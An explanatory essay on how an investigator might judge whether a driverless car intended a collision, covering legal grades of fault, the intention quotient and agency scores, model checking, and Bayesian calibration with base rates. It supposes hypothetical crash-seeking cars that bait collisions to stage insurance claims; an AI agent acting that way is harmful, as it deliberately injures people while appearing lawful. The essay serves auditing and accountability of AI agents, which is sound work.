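# Setting the threshold for judging that an agent intended harm

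## Why intent has to be judged on partial evidence

An agent, whether a person or a machine, intends a harm when it acts in order to cause that harm. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian. Skid marks, cameras and the car's logs can show how fast it was going, what path it took and when it braked, but they don't directly show whether it was trying to hit the pedestrian. Whoever judges the case has to infer that from the available evidence and decide how strong the inference must be to support a verdict.

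Courts have long judged human drivers' intent on partial evidence. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal method for judging the intent of machines, with a running example of a driverless car that hits a pedestrian crossing the road. The method calculates an intention quotient, a score for how closely the car's behaviour fits an aim to cause the collision. Someone still has to decide how high the score must be to conclude that the car intended the collision. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), the doctoral thesis that develops the method further, describes the thresholds in its worked example as "reasonable arbitrary choices".

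Collisions vary widely in how much doubt they leave about intent. On 26 May 2025 Paul Doyle drove into the crowds at Liverpool FC's victory parade and injured 134 people. He denied all 31 charges, most of which required proof of intent, then admitted them on the second day of his trial. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, in *Man jailed for driving his car into Liverpool FC's victory parade crowds* (2025), he had lost his temper and meant to cause serious harm. He was sentenced to 21 years and six months.

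On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to that account, the car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, and it braked, hit her and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries. Nothing in the account suggests that the car was trying to hit her. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation and noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that the regulator wanted to know whether the car had obeyed traffic law and shown the caution that a school area calls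 for, which is a question about a lesser kind of fault than intent.

### The four grades of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute drafted for US legislatures, sorts culpable states of mind into four grades, from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence. The same collision at a crosswalk could fall under any of the four grades.

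A driver acts with purpose if causing the result is her "conscious object", as when she steers at a pedestrian in order to hit him. The Code uses "intentionally" to mean the same thing. She acts with knowledge if hitting someone is not her object but she is aware that it is practically certain, as when she drives through a packed crossing only because she is late. She is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when she sees that a parked truck hides the crossing, realises that someone may be behind it, and does not slow down. She is negligent if she is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it, as when she is reading a message and never notices the crossing. For both recklessness and negligence, the Code requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so an ordinary lapse is not enough.

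Purpose depends on what the agent aims at, while knowledge and recklessness depend on what it is aware of, so the grades are not a scale of how likely the harm was. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, borrows the example of an assassin who shoots from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If the bullet kills, he still intended the death. A reckless driver may have put people in far greater danger without aiming to hurt anyone. The Code also counts a conditional purpose as a purpose in most cases, which matters for a car that would hit someone only if an easy chance came up.

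Liability follows the grade closely. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance allows a murder charge where a driver used the vehicle as a weapon, intending to kill or cause grievous bodily harm, and adds that this is "not a question of the standard of driving". The lesser charges are, in descending order, manslaughter, causing death by dangerous driving (far below the standard of a competent and careful driver) and causing death by careless driving (merely below that standard). Under the guidance, a fatal result does not by itself turn careless driving into dangerous driving. In civil claims, negligence is usually enough for liability, but Ashton notes that intent can justify punitive damages on top of compensation.

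Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) argue in *'Put the Car on the Stand'* that when the law penalises an unintended harm, it almost always punishes the intended version too, usually as heavily as it can. They cite US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog can tell the difference between being kicked and being stumbled over.

Moral philosophers disagree about whether people are responsible for harm they did not foresee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes foresight views, on which people answer only for consequences they foresaw, from foreseeability views, on which they also answer for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen. Suppose a driver picks up her phone, doesn't notice a crossing, and causes a collision. She is responsible on a foresight view only if she foresaw such a collision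 when she picked up the phone, but she may be responsible on a foreseeability view even if she didn't.

A driverless car cannot commit a crime under present law, so any penalty falls on whoever is responsible for it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues think it is plausible to hold the maker of a car that harms intentionally to a higher standard than the maker of one that harms negligently or by accident. Judson and colleagues take a similar view without deciding whether machines have minds. Under their approach, an investigator may conclude that a company released a program whose behaviour is consistent with a purposeful attempt to cause harm.

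### Two meanings of "partly intentional"

When people call a collision "partly intentional", they may mean that the evidence of full intention is incomplete, or that the evidence is complete and shows something less than intention, such as recklessness. Many disputes over thresholds arise because people confuse these two meanings.

Judson and colleagues analyse a crash in which a driverless car sees another car signalling a right turn, enters the intersection without the right of way, and hits the other car when it goes straight on instead of turning. Three kinds of driverless car could have done this: a reasonable one that relied on the signal, an impatient one that did not care about the risk, and one that looks for opportunities to crash, perhaps to stage insurance claims. Asking for an explanation would not help much, because the reasonable car and the crash-seeking car would have the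 same explanation, that going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

Judson and colleagues distinguish the reasonable, impatient and crash-seeking cars by asking what each would have done in altered circumstances. A different turn signal could have kept only the reasonable car stationary. If it had arrived first, with the other car not signalling a turn, only the crash-seeking car would have waited, as if to bait the other driver into crossing in front of it. The impatient car would have gone in both cases.

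Before anyone asks these questions, the investigator has incomplete evidence, and the agent may have fully intended the harm. If the answer to both questions is no, the investigator has good evidence of recklessness, but more evidence of recklessness will not show that the agent aimed to cause harm.

Using numbers makes it easier to confuse a court's confidence about a driver's state of mind with the risk the driver thought she was taking, since both are probabilities. One court might be 60 per cent sure that a driver was aiming at a pedestrian. Another might be 99 per cent sure that a driver knew she was running a 10 per cent risk of hitting one. The 60 and 99 per cent figures measure the courts' confidence, while the 10 per cent figure measures the danger as the driver saw it and is part of the definition of what she did wrong.

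English law once treated proof that a result was foreseeable as proof that the defendant intended it. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), as Ashton recounts, the court held that a person intended the natural consequences of an act if a reasonable person would have foreseen them. The law soon abandoned this rule because it brought intention too close to gross negligence and blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

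The same mistake can occur when people argue about where to set the threshold. Someone may want a lower threshold for intent because the car drove with appalling disregard for others. That is a reason to punish recklessness more severely, whereas lowering the threshold would attribute to the car an aim it did not have. Someone else may want a lower threshold because intent is so hard to prove. That argument is about evidence, so the reply has to address whether more evidence is available and how many mistaken verdicts are tolerable without it.

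Under the Code, proof of a higher grade also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and the English guidance reserves homicide charges for cases with a realistic prospect of conviction. So a driver who aimed at a pedestrian may be convicted of dangerous driving if nobody can prove the aim. Anyone who later reads the conviction cannot tell whether the driver meant to hit the pedestrian and prosecutors couldn't prove it, or never meant to at all.

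Cano Córdoba and colleagues label every score between their lower and upper cut-offs "not enough evidence", which treats a middling score as a sign that evidence is missing. Sometimes it will be, but an agent that is indifferent to the pedestrian could plausibly score in the middle too, and might stay there however many scenarios the investigator tried.

### Why the evidence comes in degrees

Nobody can observe an intention directly, so it has to be inferred. The trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case that Ashton quotes, told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, and that they had to judge it by what he did, what he said and all the circumstances. Judson and colleagues likewise say that a court cannot replay a person's thoughts, so it reconstructs them from the facts. People may be poor witnesses even to their own intentions. The philosopher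 Gideon Rosen, asking how anyone could establish that a wrongdoer acted against his own moral judgement, refers to the "opacity of the mind", including one's own.

The Doyle case shows how intent can be reconstructed from partial evidence. The police collected hundreds of hours of footage, which showed him speeding and running red lights on the way into the city, as a reckless driver might also do. It also showed him shouting abuse and driving at people who were trying to get out of the way, and he kept revving the engine when he knew that people were trapped underneath. Each of these facts makes an intention to harm more likely, some by a great deal, and the case for intent rested on all of them together.

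In the older belief-desire-intention approach, programmers built agents that stored their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly and derived their actions from them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues observe that one could find out whether a car built this way intended a collision by reading the intention in its code. Engineers now build many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them. The resulting agent has no entry in its code marked "intention". Ashton is more hopeful about looking inside algorithms, but concedes that some reinforcement learners never explicitly predict the results of their actions.

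An investigator can examine the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. This is more than a jury gets. The investigator can run the policy again in a changed situation and see what it does, and Judson and colleagues point out that a car, unlike a human witness, cannot lie about what it would do. But this evidence only shows behaviour, which the investigator still has to interpret.

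Working out where a policy leads also requires a model of the world. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use a standard one, the Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the agent's actions, and the probabilities of what follows each action in each situation. These probabilities depend only on the present situation and the action, so the description of a situation must include anything from the past that still matters.

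In the thesis's version of the pedestrian case, a situation consists of the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position, how slippery the road is and whether a parked truck blocks the view. The car can brake, accelerate or coast. Braking on the dry road randomly takes one or two metres per second off the car's speed, but braking in a puddle near the crosswalk may have no effect. The pedestrian also moves randomly, but tends to use the crosswalk and stay out of the car's way. The model has about 120,000 situations, and a computer can use it to calculate the probability of a collision under any policy.

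If agents were perfect, this would be enough for a simple test. A car that wanted a collision, knew its world exactly and acted flawlessly would follow a policy that made the collision as probable as possible, and any car that did less would be in the clear. Cano Córdoba gives three reasons why an agent that does aim at something may fall short of the best policy for it:

- Its training may have stopped too early, so that it pursues the aim clumsily.
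- It may be balancing several goals. The crash-seeking car that Judson and colleagues describe also avoids blatant traffic violations, such as weaving into an oncoming lane, and therefore lets many chances go by.
- Its picture of the world may be wrong. A car that learned to drive on dry roads could misjudge the puddle and miss the person it was aiming at.

The investigator can also cause the last of these problems by using a model that simplifies the agent's training environment and so loses some detail of the agent's behaviour.

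An agent that does not intend harm can still look guilty. Cano Córdoba notes that even an agent acting at random might, by chance, behave just as an intentional one would. A car trying only to reach its destination quickly will do some of the same things as a car trying to hit pedestrians. And when the car could have done little to change the outcome, as may happen when a child runs out at close range, its choices provide very little evidence of intent either way.

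### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Evidence of intent comes in degrees, but a tribunal must either find intent or not. The threshold is the level of evidence at which it does. No threshold sorts every case correctly, because a clumsy attacker and an innocent agent in a hurry can behave alike. With the same evidence, a higher threshold produces fewer false findings (intent found where there was none) but more missed findings (intent present but not found). Only better evidence can reduce both. Without it, the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

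Courts state their thresholds, called standards of proof, in words. Civil courts in many countries decide by the "preponderance of the evidence", which means that a claim must be more likely true than not. Criminal courts typically require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is much more demanding. The same footage can therefore be enough to make a driver pay damages for injuring someone on purpose but not enough to convict him of it. Cano Córdoba gives these two standards as examples of ones that the method's cut-offs could be adjusted to suit.

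The standard of proof depends on more than which court is sitting. Although the *Model Penal Code* is a criminal statute, a defendant who says he relied on an official but mistaken statement of the law has to prove it only by a preponderance of the evidence. The standard also stays the same for lesser grades of fault. To convict a driver of a reckless killing, a criminal court has to be as sure that she was reckless as it would have to be that she meant to kill if the charge were murder.

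## Scoring how closely behaviour fits an aim to harm

A car that is trying to hit a pedestrian will usually make a collision more likely than other cars would in its place. Cano Córdoba and colleagues built a score on this idea in 2023, and Cano Córdoba revised the method in the 2025 thesis. A poster for the original paper lists two questions for an investigator: what could the agent have done differently, and how would it have behaved in different situations? The intention quotient addresses the first question. To answer the second, the investigator has to generate counterfactual scenarios, but only if the actual events don't settle the matter.

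### The score at one moment

The method treats events as a sequence of states, which are the situations in its model of the world. For any state, the investigator needs three probabilities of the harm:

- A, the actual probability if the agent follows its own policy from then on
- H, the highest probability that any allowed policy could produce
- L, the lowest probability that any allowed policy could produce

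The two measures are then:

intention quotient = (A − L) / (H − L)

scope of agency = H − L

The quotient is 1 if no allowed policy is more dangerous than the agent's, and 0 if none is safer. Agency is 1 if the agent could either guarantee the harm or rule it out, and close to 0 if its choices make almost no difference. Cano Córdoba treats the quotient as the amount of evidence of intent, and agency as how confident an investigator can be in that evidence.

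Suppose a car approaches a crossing, and the lowest, highest and actual probabilities of a collision are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7. Its agency is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, so it could have greatly changed the probability of a collision. Its quotient is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, so its policy is three-quarters of the way from the safest option to the most dangerous one.

All three probabilities cover future events with no time limit. A is the probability that the car will hit the pedestrian at any later point, so the quotient at one moment depends on everything the car would do afterwards. A car that is speeding now but always brakes hard when someone steps out could have a low quotient. The score for a given moment is also the same whether or not a collision followed, so bad luck doesn't count as evidence of intent.

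### Finding the highest and lowest probabilities

The car in the thesis has three possible actions in each of about 120,000 states, so the number of possible policies has roughly 57,000 digits. No computer could try them all. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use probabilistic model checking, a set of algorithms that calculate the exact probability of reaching a given outcome in a model.

A standard way to do this is to work backwards from the harm. The computer gives every collision state a value of 1 and every other state a starting value of 0. It then goes through the other states one at a time. For each action available in a state, it averages the values of the states that might come next, weighted by how likely each one is, and keeps the largest of these averages as the state's new value. It repeats these updates until the values stop changing.

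Suppose accelerating is equally likely to lead to a state where the highest probability of a collision is 0.9 or one where it is 0.5, while braking leads to a state where it is 0.3. Accelerating gives an average of 0.7 and braking gives 0.3, so the highest probability of a collision from the present state is 0.7. Keeping the smallest average at each step gives the lowest probability. To find the actual probability, the computer uses the action given by the agent's policy at each step.

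The most dangerous and safest policies never need memory or randomness, so this procedure finds the true extremes even if the agent uses them. The agent's own probability can be harder to calculate. If its choices depend on what it remembers, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of its memory. If it chooses at random with unknown probabilities, the investigator has to sample its decisions many times. If it runs on a neural network, the investigator first has to translate it into a policy for the model, at least for the states that matter.

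The model also includes everyone else in the scene. It represents the pedestrian by her probabilities of moving one way or another, without giving her a policy, and it would represent another driver in the same way. Cano Córdoba argues that this is reasonable for judging a single agent, because it makes no difference to that agent whether other people's movements come from planning or chance, as long as the probabilities are accurate. Any errors in the probabilities carry over into A, H and L.

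### Leaving out unrealistic policies

Cano Córdoba and colleagues restrict the calculation to a comparison set of policies, because the safest possible car would never leave its parking space and it would be unfair to compare other cars with it. In their study of a collision, they exclude cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. They also mention that policies could be excluded for failing requirements of fairness or of progress towards a destination.

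The choice of comparison set can change the score considerably. Suppose a car has a 0.5 probability of hitting someone, and the probabilities for realistic policies range from 0.3 to 0.9. Its quotient is 0.33 and its agency is 0.6. If the investigator adds a policy of never moving to the comparison set, the lowest probability falls to 0, the quotient rises to 0.56 and agency rises to 0.9. The car now looks more like one that is trying to hit people, and the investigator is more confident in that impression, although the car's driving hasn't changed.

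Excluding dangerous policies has a different effect. If the investigator decides that no realistic car would mount the pavement, and this lowers the highest probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the quotient doubles from 0.33 to 0.67 while agency halves to 0.3. How demanding a threshold of 0.75 is therefore depends on which policies are in the comparison set, so a manufacturer and an injured pedestrian would have good reason to argue about the set before any threshold.

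The thesis requires the agent's own policy to belong to the comparison set, a condition missing from the 2023 paper. Without this condition, an agent could be more dangerous or safer than every policy in the set, and its quotient would then fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

### Scoring a sequence of events

A collision unfolds over several states, and the car may have had far more influence in some than in others. For a sequence, the scope of agency is the plain average of its values in the individual states. The intention quotient is a weighted average, with each state's agency as its weight:

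quotient for a sequence = sum of (agency × quotient) / sum of agency

Here is a sequence of two states, the first of which is the approach to the crossing described above.

| | Lowest | Highest | Actual | Quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |

The weighted quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.78. Mean agency is 0.45.

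A plain average of the two quotients would have been 0.88. This would weight both states equally, even though the car earns its perfect score of 1 in state 2 by raising the probability of a collision only from 0.2 to 0.3, and its choice in state 1 affects that probability much more.

Weighting also limits how much an agent can improve its record by acting safely when it has little influence. Suppose the car had acted as safely as possible in state 2, for a quotient of 0. A plain average would fall to 0.38, while the weighted quotient would fall only to 0.67. In a similar case in Cano Córdoba's thesis, an agent stays close to the most dangerous policy while it has real influence and moves towards the safest one only in the last state. Cano Córdoba calls this "too little and too late" to exonerate the agent.

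Multiplying a state's agency by its quotient gives A − L, the amount by which the agent's policy raises the probability of harm above the minimum. The weighted quotient is therefore the total of these increases divided by the total that was possible. In the example, the car added 0.7 out of a possible 0.9. If the agent has no influence in a state, the quotient there would be zero divided by zero, but the weighted quotient can still be calculated because that state adds nothing to either total.

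If the investigator adds two states in which the car's choices make no difference, mean agency falls from 0.45 to about 0.23, while the weighted quotient stays at 0.78. The collision itself is always such a state, since by then no policy can prevent it. The definitions also don't specify how long before the collision the sequence should begin, so the investigator must decide. That decision can determine whether a verdict is possible, because the method requires a minimum level of agency for any verdict.

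The thesis applies the same averages to groups of states that don't form a sequence. For example, an investigator who wanted to know how a car behaves around walls could score it over every state with a wall nearby.

### Why the score is relative to what was possible

People can fully intend a harm that they have little chance of causing, as an assassin does when he shoots from too far away. In *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, Placani and Broadhead (2021) imagine that Devin decides to blind his husband and goes online for a chemical to put in his contact lens solution. In one version, the only chemical on sale has a 10 per cent chance of blinding his husband. In the other, Devin makes the same decision and the same effort but finds a chemical with a 60 per cent chance.

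Placani and Broadhead argue that Devin is plausibly just as blameworthy in both versions, because he had no control over which chemical was available and would have bought the stronger one if he could. They acknowledge that people who think luck can affect blame may disagree about how much to blame him, but he is trying to blind his husband in both versions.

The intention quotient gives the right result here. If the chemical on sale is the most dangerous means available to Devin, and doing nothing would carry no risk, his quotient is 1 with both the weak chemical (0.1 / 0.1) and the strong one (0.6 / 0.6). Only his agency differs, at 0.1 with the weak chemical and 0.6 with the strong one.

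A score based on the probability of harm alone would separate the two versions. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, use a score of this kind to explain the behaviour of agents whose code they cannot inspect. They watch an agent, count how often it takes each action in each state and what happens next, and calculate the probability that it will fulfil a goal that a human observer has suggested. They use that probability to measure the agent's intention, and attribute an intention only when the probability reaches a "commitment threshold". The person seeking the explanation sets this threshold according to how sceptical they are.

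This works well for predicting what an agent will do, such as whether a cleaning robot is on its way to its charger, but less well for deciding whether someone meant to cause harm. With a threshold of 0.5, Devin would count as intending to blind his husband when he had the strong chemical but not when he had the weak one. A car on sheet ice that was doing everything it could to stop would also count as intending to collide if its probability of a collision was still 0.9. However, if other policies could only have raised that probability to 0.95, the car's intention quotient would be 0.

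Devin's case also shows a weakness in how Cano Córdoba and colleagues use agency. They require a minimum level of agency before any verdict, and set it at 0.5 in their study. At that level, an investigator could find that Devin intended the harm when he used the strong chemical, but would have to withhold a verdict when he used the weak one. Low agency is a good reason for caution in the case of a car on a wet road, because a choice that hardly affects the outcome could easily have another explanation. Putting a dangerous chemical in someone's contact lens solution is much harder to explain innocently, however weak the chemical is. How strongly an act points to intent depends on how often people without that intent would do the same thing, and neither the quotient nor agency measures this.

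### Whether the agent stuck to its aim

A weighted average ignores the order of events. A car that ignores a pedestrian at first and then turns towards her can have the same quotient as one that heads for her and then turns away. The 2023 paper suggested that the quotient could serve as a rough measure of commitment but did not model changes of mind over time. The thesis adds a separate definition of commitment, based on the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's idea that an agent with a persistent goal keeps pursuing that goal until the agent believes it is achieved or out of reach.

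Cano Córdoba's version uses two cut-offs, one close to 0 and one fairly high. The harm counts as still open in a state if it is neither practically impossible nor practically certain, meaning that its highest probability is above the small cut-off and its lowest probability is below 1 minus the small cut-off. An agent is committed to the harm if, after some point in the sequence, the agent's quotient is at or above the high cut-off in every state where the harm is still open.

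With cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.75, the car in the two-state example counts as committed because the collision is open in both states and its quotients are 0.75 and 1. If the car had taken the safest action in state 2, it would not count as committed, even though its weighted quotient would still be 0.67. The 0.05 cut-off allows an agent to still count as committed if it gives up on a harm that has become too unlikely or turns to something else once the harm is almost guaranteed.

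The definition of commitment has a gap because it allows the starting point to be the last state in the sequence. If the sequence ends in a collision, the harm is already certain in that state, so the agent has no further test to pass. Every agent involved in a collision would therefore count as committed to it, including one that braked as hard as it could throughout. The definition would need to require at least one state after the starting point, and preferably several, in which the harm was still uncertain. The gap doesn't affect any verdicts, because the method's decision rule doesn't use commitment.

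### Scoring avoidance instead of harm

An investigator could also score how closely the car's behaviour fits an aim to avoid the pedestrian. Cano Córdoba proves that this score is always 1 minus the intention quotient for hitting her, and that agency is the same for both aims.

The proof is short. The probability of avoiding a harm is 1 minus the probability of causing it, so the agent's actual probability of avoidance is 1 − A. The policy that is best at avoiding the harm is the one least likely to cause it, which makes the highest probability of avoidance 1 − L and the lowest 1 − H. Agency for avoidance is (1 − L) − (1 − H), which is H − L, as before. The quotient for avoidance is

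((1 − A) − (1 − H)) / (H − L) = (H − A) / (H − L)

and this equals 1 minus (A − L) / (H − L). In state 1 of the example, the car scores 0.75 for hitting the pedestrian and 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, for avoiding her. The result carries over to sequences, because the weights are the same for both scores.

A manufacturer cannot get a more favourable answer by asking whether its car was trying to avoid people instead of whether it was trying to hit them.

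### From a score to a verdict

The decision rule for a sequence uses three thresholds:

- If mean agency is at or above the agency threshold and the quotient is at or above the upper threshold, there is evidence of intentional behaviour.
- If mean agency is at or above the agency threshold and the quotient is at or below the lower threshold, there is evidence of non-intentional behaviour.
- In all other cases there is not enough evidence, and the investigator goes on to generate counterfactual scenarios.

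The 2023 paper also allowed verdicts on single states using the quotient alone, with no minimum level of agency. Under that rule, State 2 in the example would have been enough for a finding of intent, based on a 0.1 difference in the probability of a collision. The thesis drops this rule.

In their car study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues set the lower threshold at 0.25, the upper threshold at 0.75 and the agency threshold at 0.5. With these settings, the two-state example ends without a verdict. Its quotient of 0.78 is high enough for a finding of intent, but its mean agency of 0.45 is slightly too low. With an agency threshold of 0.4, an investigator would have found that the car intended the collision.

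The lower threshold is demanding because, by the result about avoidance, a quotient of 0.25 for hitting the pedestrian is a quotient of 0.75 for avoiding her. A finding of no intent therefore requires as much evidence that the car was trying to avoid the collision as a finding of intent requires that it was trying to cause it. A careful driver can meet this standard, but an indifferent one may not, even if it never aimed to hit anyone.

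### The first result of the car study

The study uses the crosswalk model described earlier, with a street 60 metres long. The car moves at up to 5 metres per second, or about 11 mph. Accelerating on the dry road adds one or two metres per second at random, and coasting either maintains the car's speed or reduces it by one metre per second. The slippery stretch runs from the 20-metre mark to the 45-metre mark, and the parked truck blocks the car's view of the pedestrian. The pedestrian can move one metre in any direction or stand still. A setting from 0 (completely cautious) to 1 (completely heedless) controls how willing she is to step within reach of the car, and here it is 0.5.

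The model has about 400,000 transitions between its states, which is small for model checking. Each calculation generally took less than a second on an ordinary computer.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a collision whenever the car and the pedestrian are within five metres of each other. The formula in both versions joins the distance along the road and the distance across it with "or", which would count many pedestrians at the far end of the street as hit. They probably meant "and". Even with "and", passing someone at a distance of four metres would count as a collision, so the quotient in this study partly measures how close the car drives to people.

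For the sequence that led to the collision, the car's quotient was 0.73 and its mean agency was 0.18. There was no verdict. Cano Córdoba attributes this to the low agency, but the quotient was also just below the upper threshold, so the result would have been the same even if the car had had much more influence over events.

Multiplying the two figures shows that, on average, the car's policy made a collision about 13 percentage points more likely than the safest allowed policy would have. The most dangerous allowed policy would have made it 18 points more likely. The car was closer to the dangerous end of the range, but the range was so narrow that this gives little evidence of an aim to harm.

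Cano Córdoba and colleagues constructed the fictional car and collision by hand to illustrate the method, according to a footnote in the thesis. They programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the opportunity, and they chose a sequence of events in which it did. They therefore knew the correct answer from the start, but the method did not reach it on the first attempt.

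Testing the method on an agent with a known aim is a sensible way to check that the calculations work, but it shows much less about how often the method would misjudge cars that other people built or trained and whose aims nobody wrote down. Cano Córdoba says a more thorough validation would ask people to judge the intentions of different agents and compare their answers with the scores. That would show whether the method agrees with human observers, who can also be wrong about what a driver was trying to do.

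## Converting a score into a probability of intent

The intention quotient runs from 0 to 1, but a quotient of 0.75 does not mean that there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent intended the harm. Many lawyers read the civil standard of proof as requiring a probability above 50 per cent. It would be a mistake to apply that standard by finding intent whenever the quotient is above 0.5.

The quotient doesn't measure how many agents with the same score intend harm. For example, when the investigator added the never-moving car to the comparison set, another car's quotient rose from 0.33 to 0.56. The investigator had learned nothing about that other car's aims, so the probability that it intended a collision should have stayed the same.

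Cano Córdoba suggests adapting the cut-offs to civil or criminal standards of proof. To do this, an investigator would need to know how often agents with and without the intent reach a given score, and how common the intent is.

### Likelihood ratios and base rates

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports one explanation over another. Here it is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the agent intended the harm than if it did not:

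likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence given intent / probability of the evidence given no intent

A ratio above 1 supports intent, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability of intent unchanged. The legal scholar Kaplow (2013) stresses in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that neither probability means much without the other. To apply Kaplow's figures to cars, suppose that 1 in 100 harm-seeking cars swerves in an unusual way, but only 1 in 1,000 other cars does. The ratio is 10, so the swerve is strong evidence of intent even though few harm-seeking cars do it. Suppose also that 1 in 5 harm-seeking cars speeds up before a crossing, but 4 in 5 other cars do. The ratio is 0.25, so speeding up is evidence against intent.

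The base rate is the share of agents of the relevant kind that intend the harm, before anyone considers the evidence about this particular agent. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the likelihood ratio. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 25 per cent, for example, is odds of 1 to 3. The rule is then:

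odds of intent after the evidence = odds of intent before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The rule above follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of intent given the evidence equals the probability of the evidence given intent, times the base rate of intent, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The same formula, with "no intent" in place of "intent", gives the probability of no intent given the evidence. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels the overall probability of the evidence and leaves the rule.

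If a quarter of cars intend harm, the odds that a given car does are 1:3 before considering the evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 1:1, a probability of 50 per cent. If the ratio is 0.5, the odds fall to 1:6, or about 14 per cent.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose every agent is harm-seeking (it intends the harm), reckless (it ignores the risk) or cautious. Of the harm-seeking agents, 70 per cent score at least 0.75, compared with 10 per cent of the reckless ones and 1 per cent of the cautious ones. All figures in this example are invented.

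An investigator uses the score on two groups of 2,000 agents. In group A, 5 per cent are harm-seeking, 25 per cent are reckless and 70 per cent are cautious. In group B, the shares are 50, 25 and 25 per cent.

| | Group A: agents | Group A: high scores | Group B: agents | Group B: high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-seeking | 100 | 70 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Reckless | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Cautious | 1,400 | 14 | 500 | 5 |
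| Total | 2,000 | 134 | 2,000 | 755 |

In group A, 70 of the 134 agents with high scores intend the harm, so a high score means a 52 per cent probability of intent. In group B, 700 of the 755 do, so the probability is 93 per cent. An agent in group A and an agent in group B could therefore behave identically and get the same score, but have different probabilities of intent.

A court wants to know the probability that a high-scoring agent is harm-seeking, which depends on the base rate. People easily confuse this with the probability that a harm-seeking agent scores high, which is 70 per cent in both groups.

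Bayes' rule gives the same answers. In group A, 64 of the 1,900 agents without intent have high scores, or 3.4 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is about 21. The odds of intent before the evidence are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 21 gives odds slightly better than even. In group B, 5.5 per cent of the agents without intent have high scores, so the likelihood ratio is about 13, and the odds of intent go from even to about 13 to 1.

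The likelihood ratio differs between the groups because "no intent" covers both reckless and cautious agents. In this example, the score is good at distinguishing harm-seeking agents from cautious ones but much worse at distinguishing them from reckless ones. High scores are 70 times as common among harm-seeking agents as among cautious agents, but only 7 times as common as among reckless agents. Reckless agents make up a larger share of the agents without intent in group B than in group A, so a high score is weaker evidence of intent in group B. Even in group A, 50 of the 64 agents that would wrongly appear to intend harm are reckless.

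Kaplow shows that the civil standard amounts to requiring a likelihood ratio greater than the odds against intent before the evidence is considered. The ratio must therefore exceed 19 in group A but only 1 in group B. A high score only just meets the standard in group A, but much weaker evidence would meet it in group B, so no single cut-off on the quotient can represent the civil standard in every group.

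A score below 0.75 also implies a different probability of intent in each group. In group A, 30 of the 1,866 agents who score below 0.75 intend the harm (1.6 per cent), compared with 300 of 1,245 in group B (24 per cent).

Even a base rate of 5 per cent may be very high for driverless cars. If only 1 car in 10,000 were harm-seeking, a quarter were reckless and the rest were cautious, the probability that a high-scoring car intended harm would be about 0.2 per cent.

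### Choosing the relevant population

Base rates depend on how the investigator counts agents. A thousand driverless cars running the same software have the same policy, so they count as one agent. The relevant base rate is therefore the share of driving programs that aim at collisions. There may be too few comparable programs to estimate that share well.

The investigator also looks only at agents that have already caused harm, and harm-seeking agents are likely to be more common among these than among agents in general. If harm-seeking cars are 1 in 10,000 of the cars on the road but 100 times as likely as other cars to hit someone, they make up about 1 in 100 of the cars that have hit someone. An investigator who starts from the higher figure has already accounted for the collision and should not count it again as evidence of intent. The rates at which different kinds of agent score above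 0.75 should also come from cases that ended in a collision, because even a cautious car may have an unusual score just before a collision.

Treating a quotient of 0.75 as a 75 per cent probability still relies on a base rate, because it implicitly assumes that the base rate and the likelihood ratio combine to give that figure. Whether it is fair to hold a base rate against a particular person or company is a separate, moral question.

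### What calibration would require

Calibrating the quotient means using cases where the truth is known to find the probability of intent for each score. The best approach would be to estimate the likelihood ratio for each score and combine it with a base rate suited to the case. A table that converted scores directly into probabilities would work only for populations with the same mix of agents as the one it came from.

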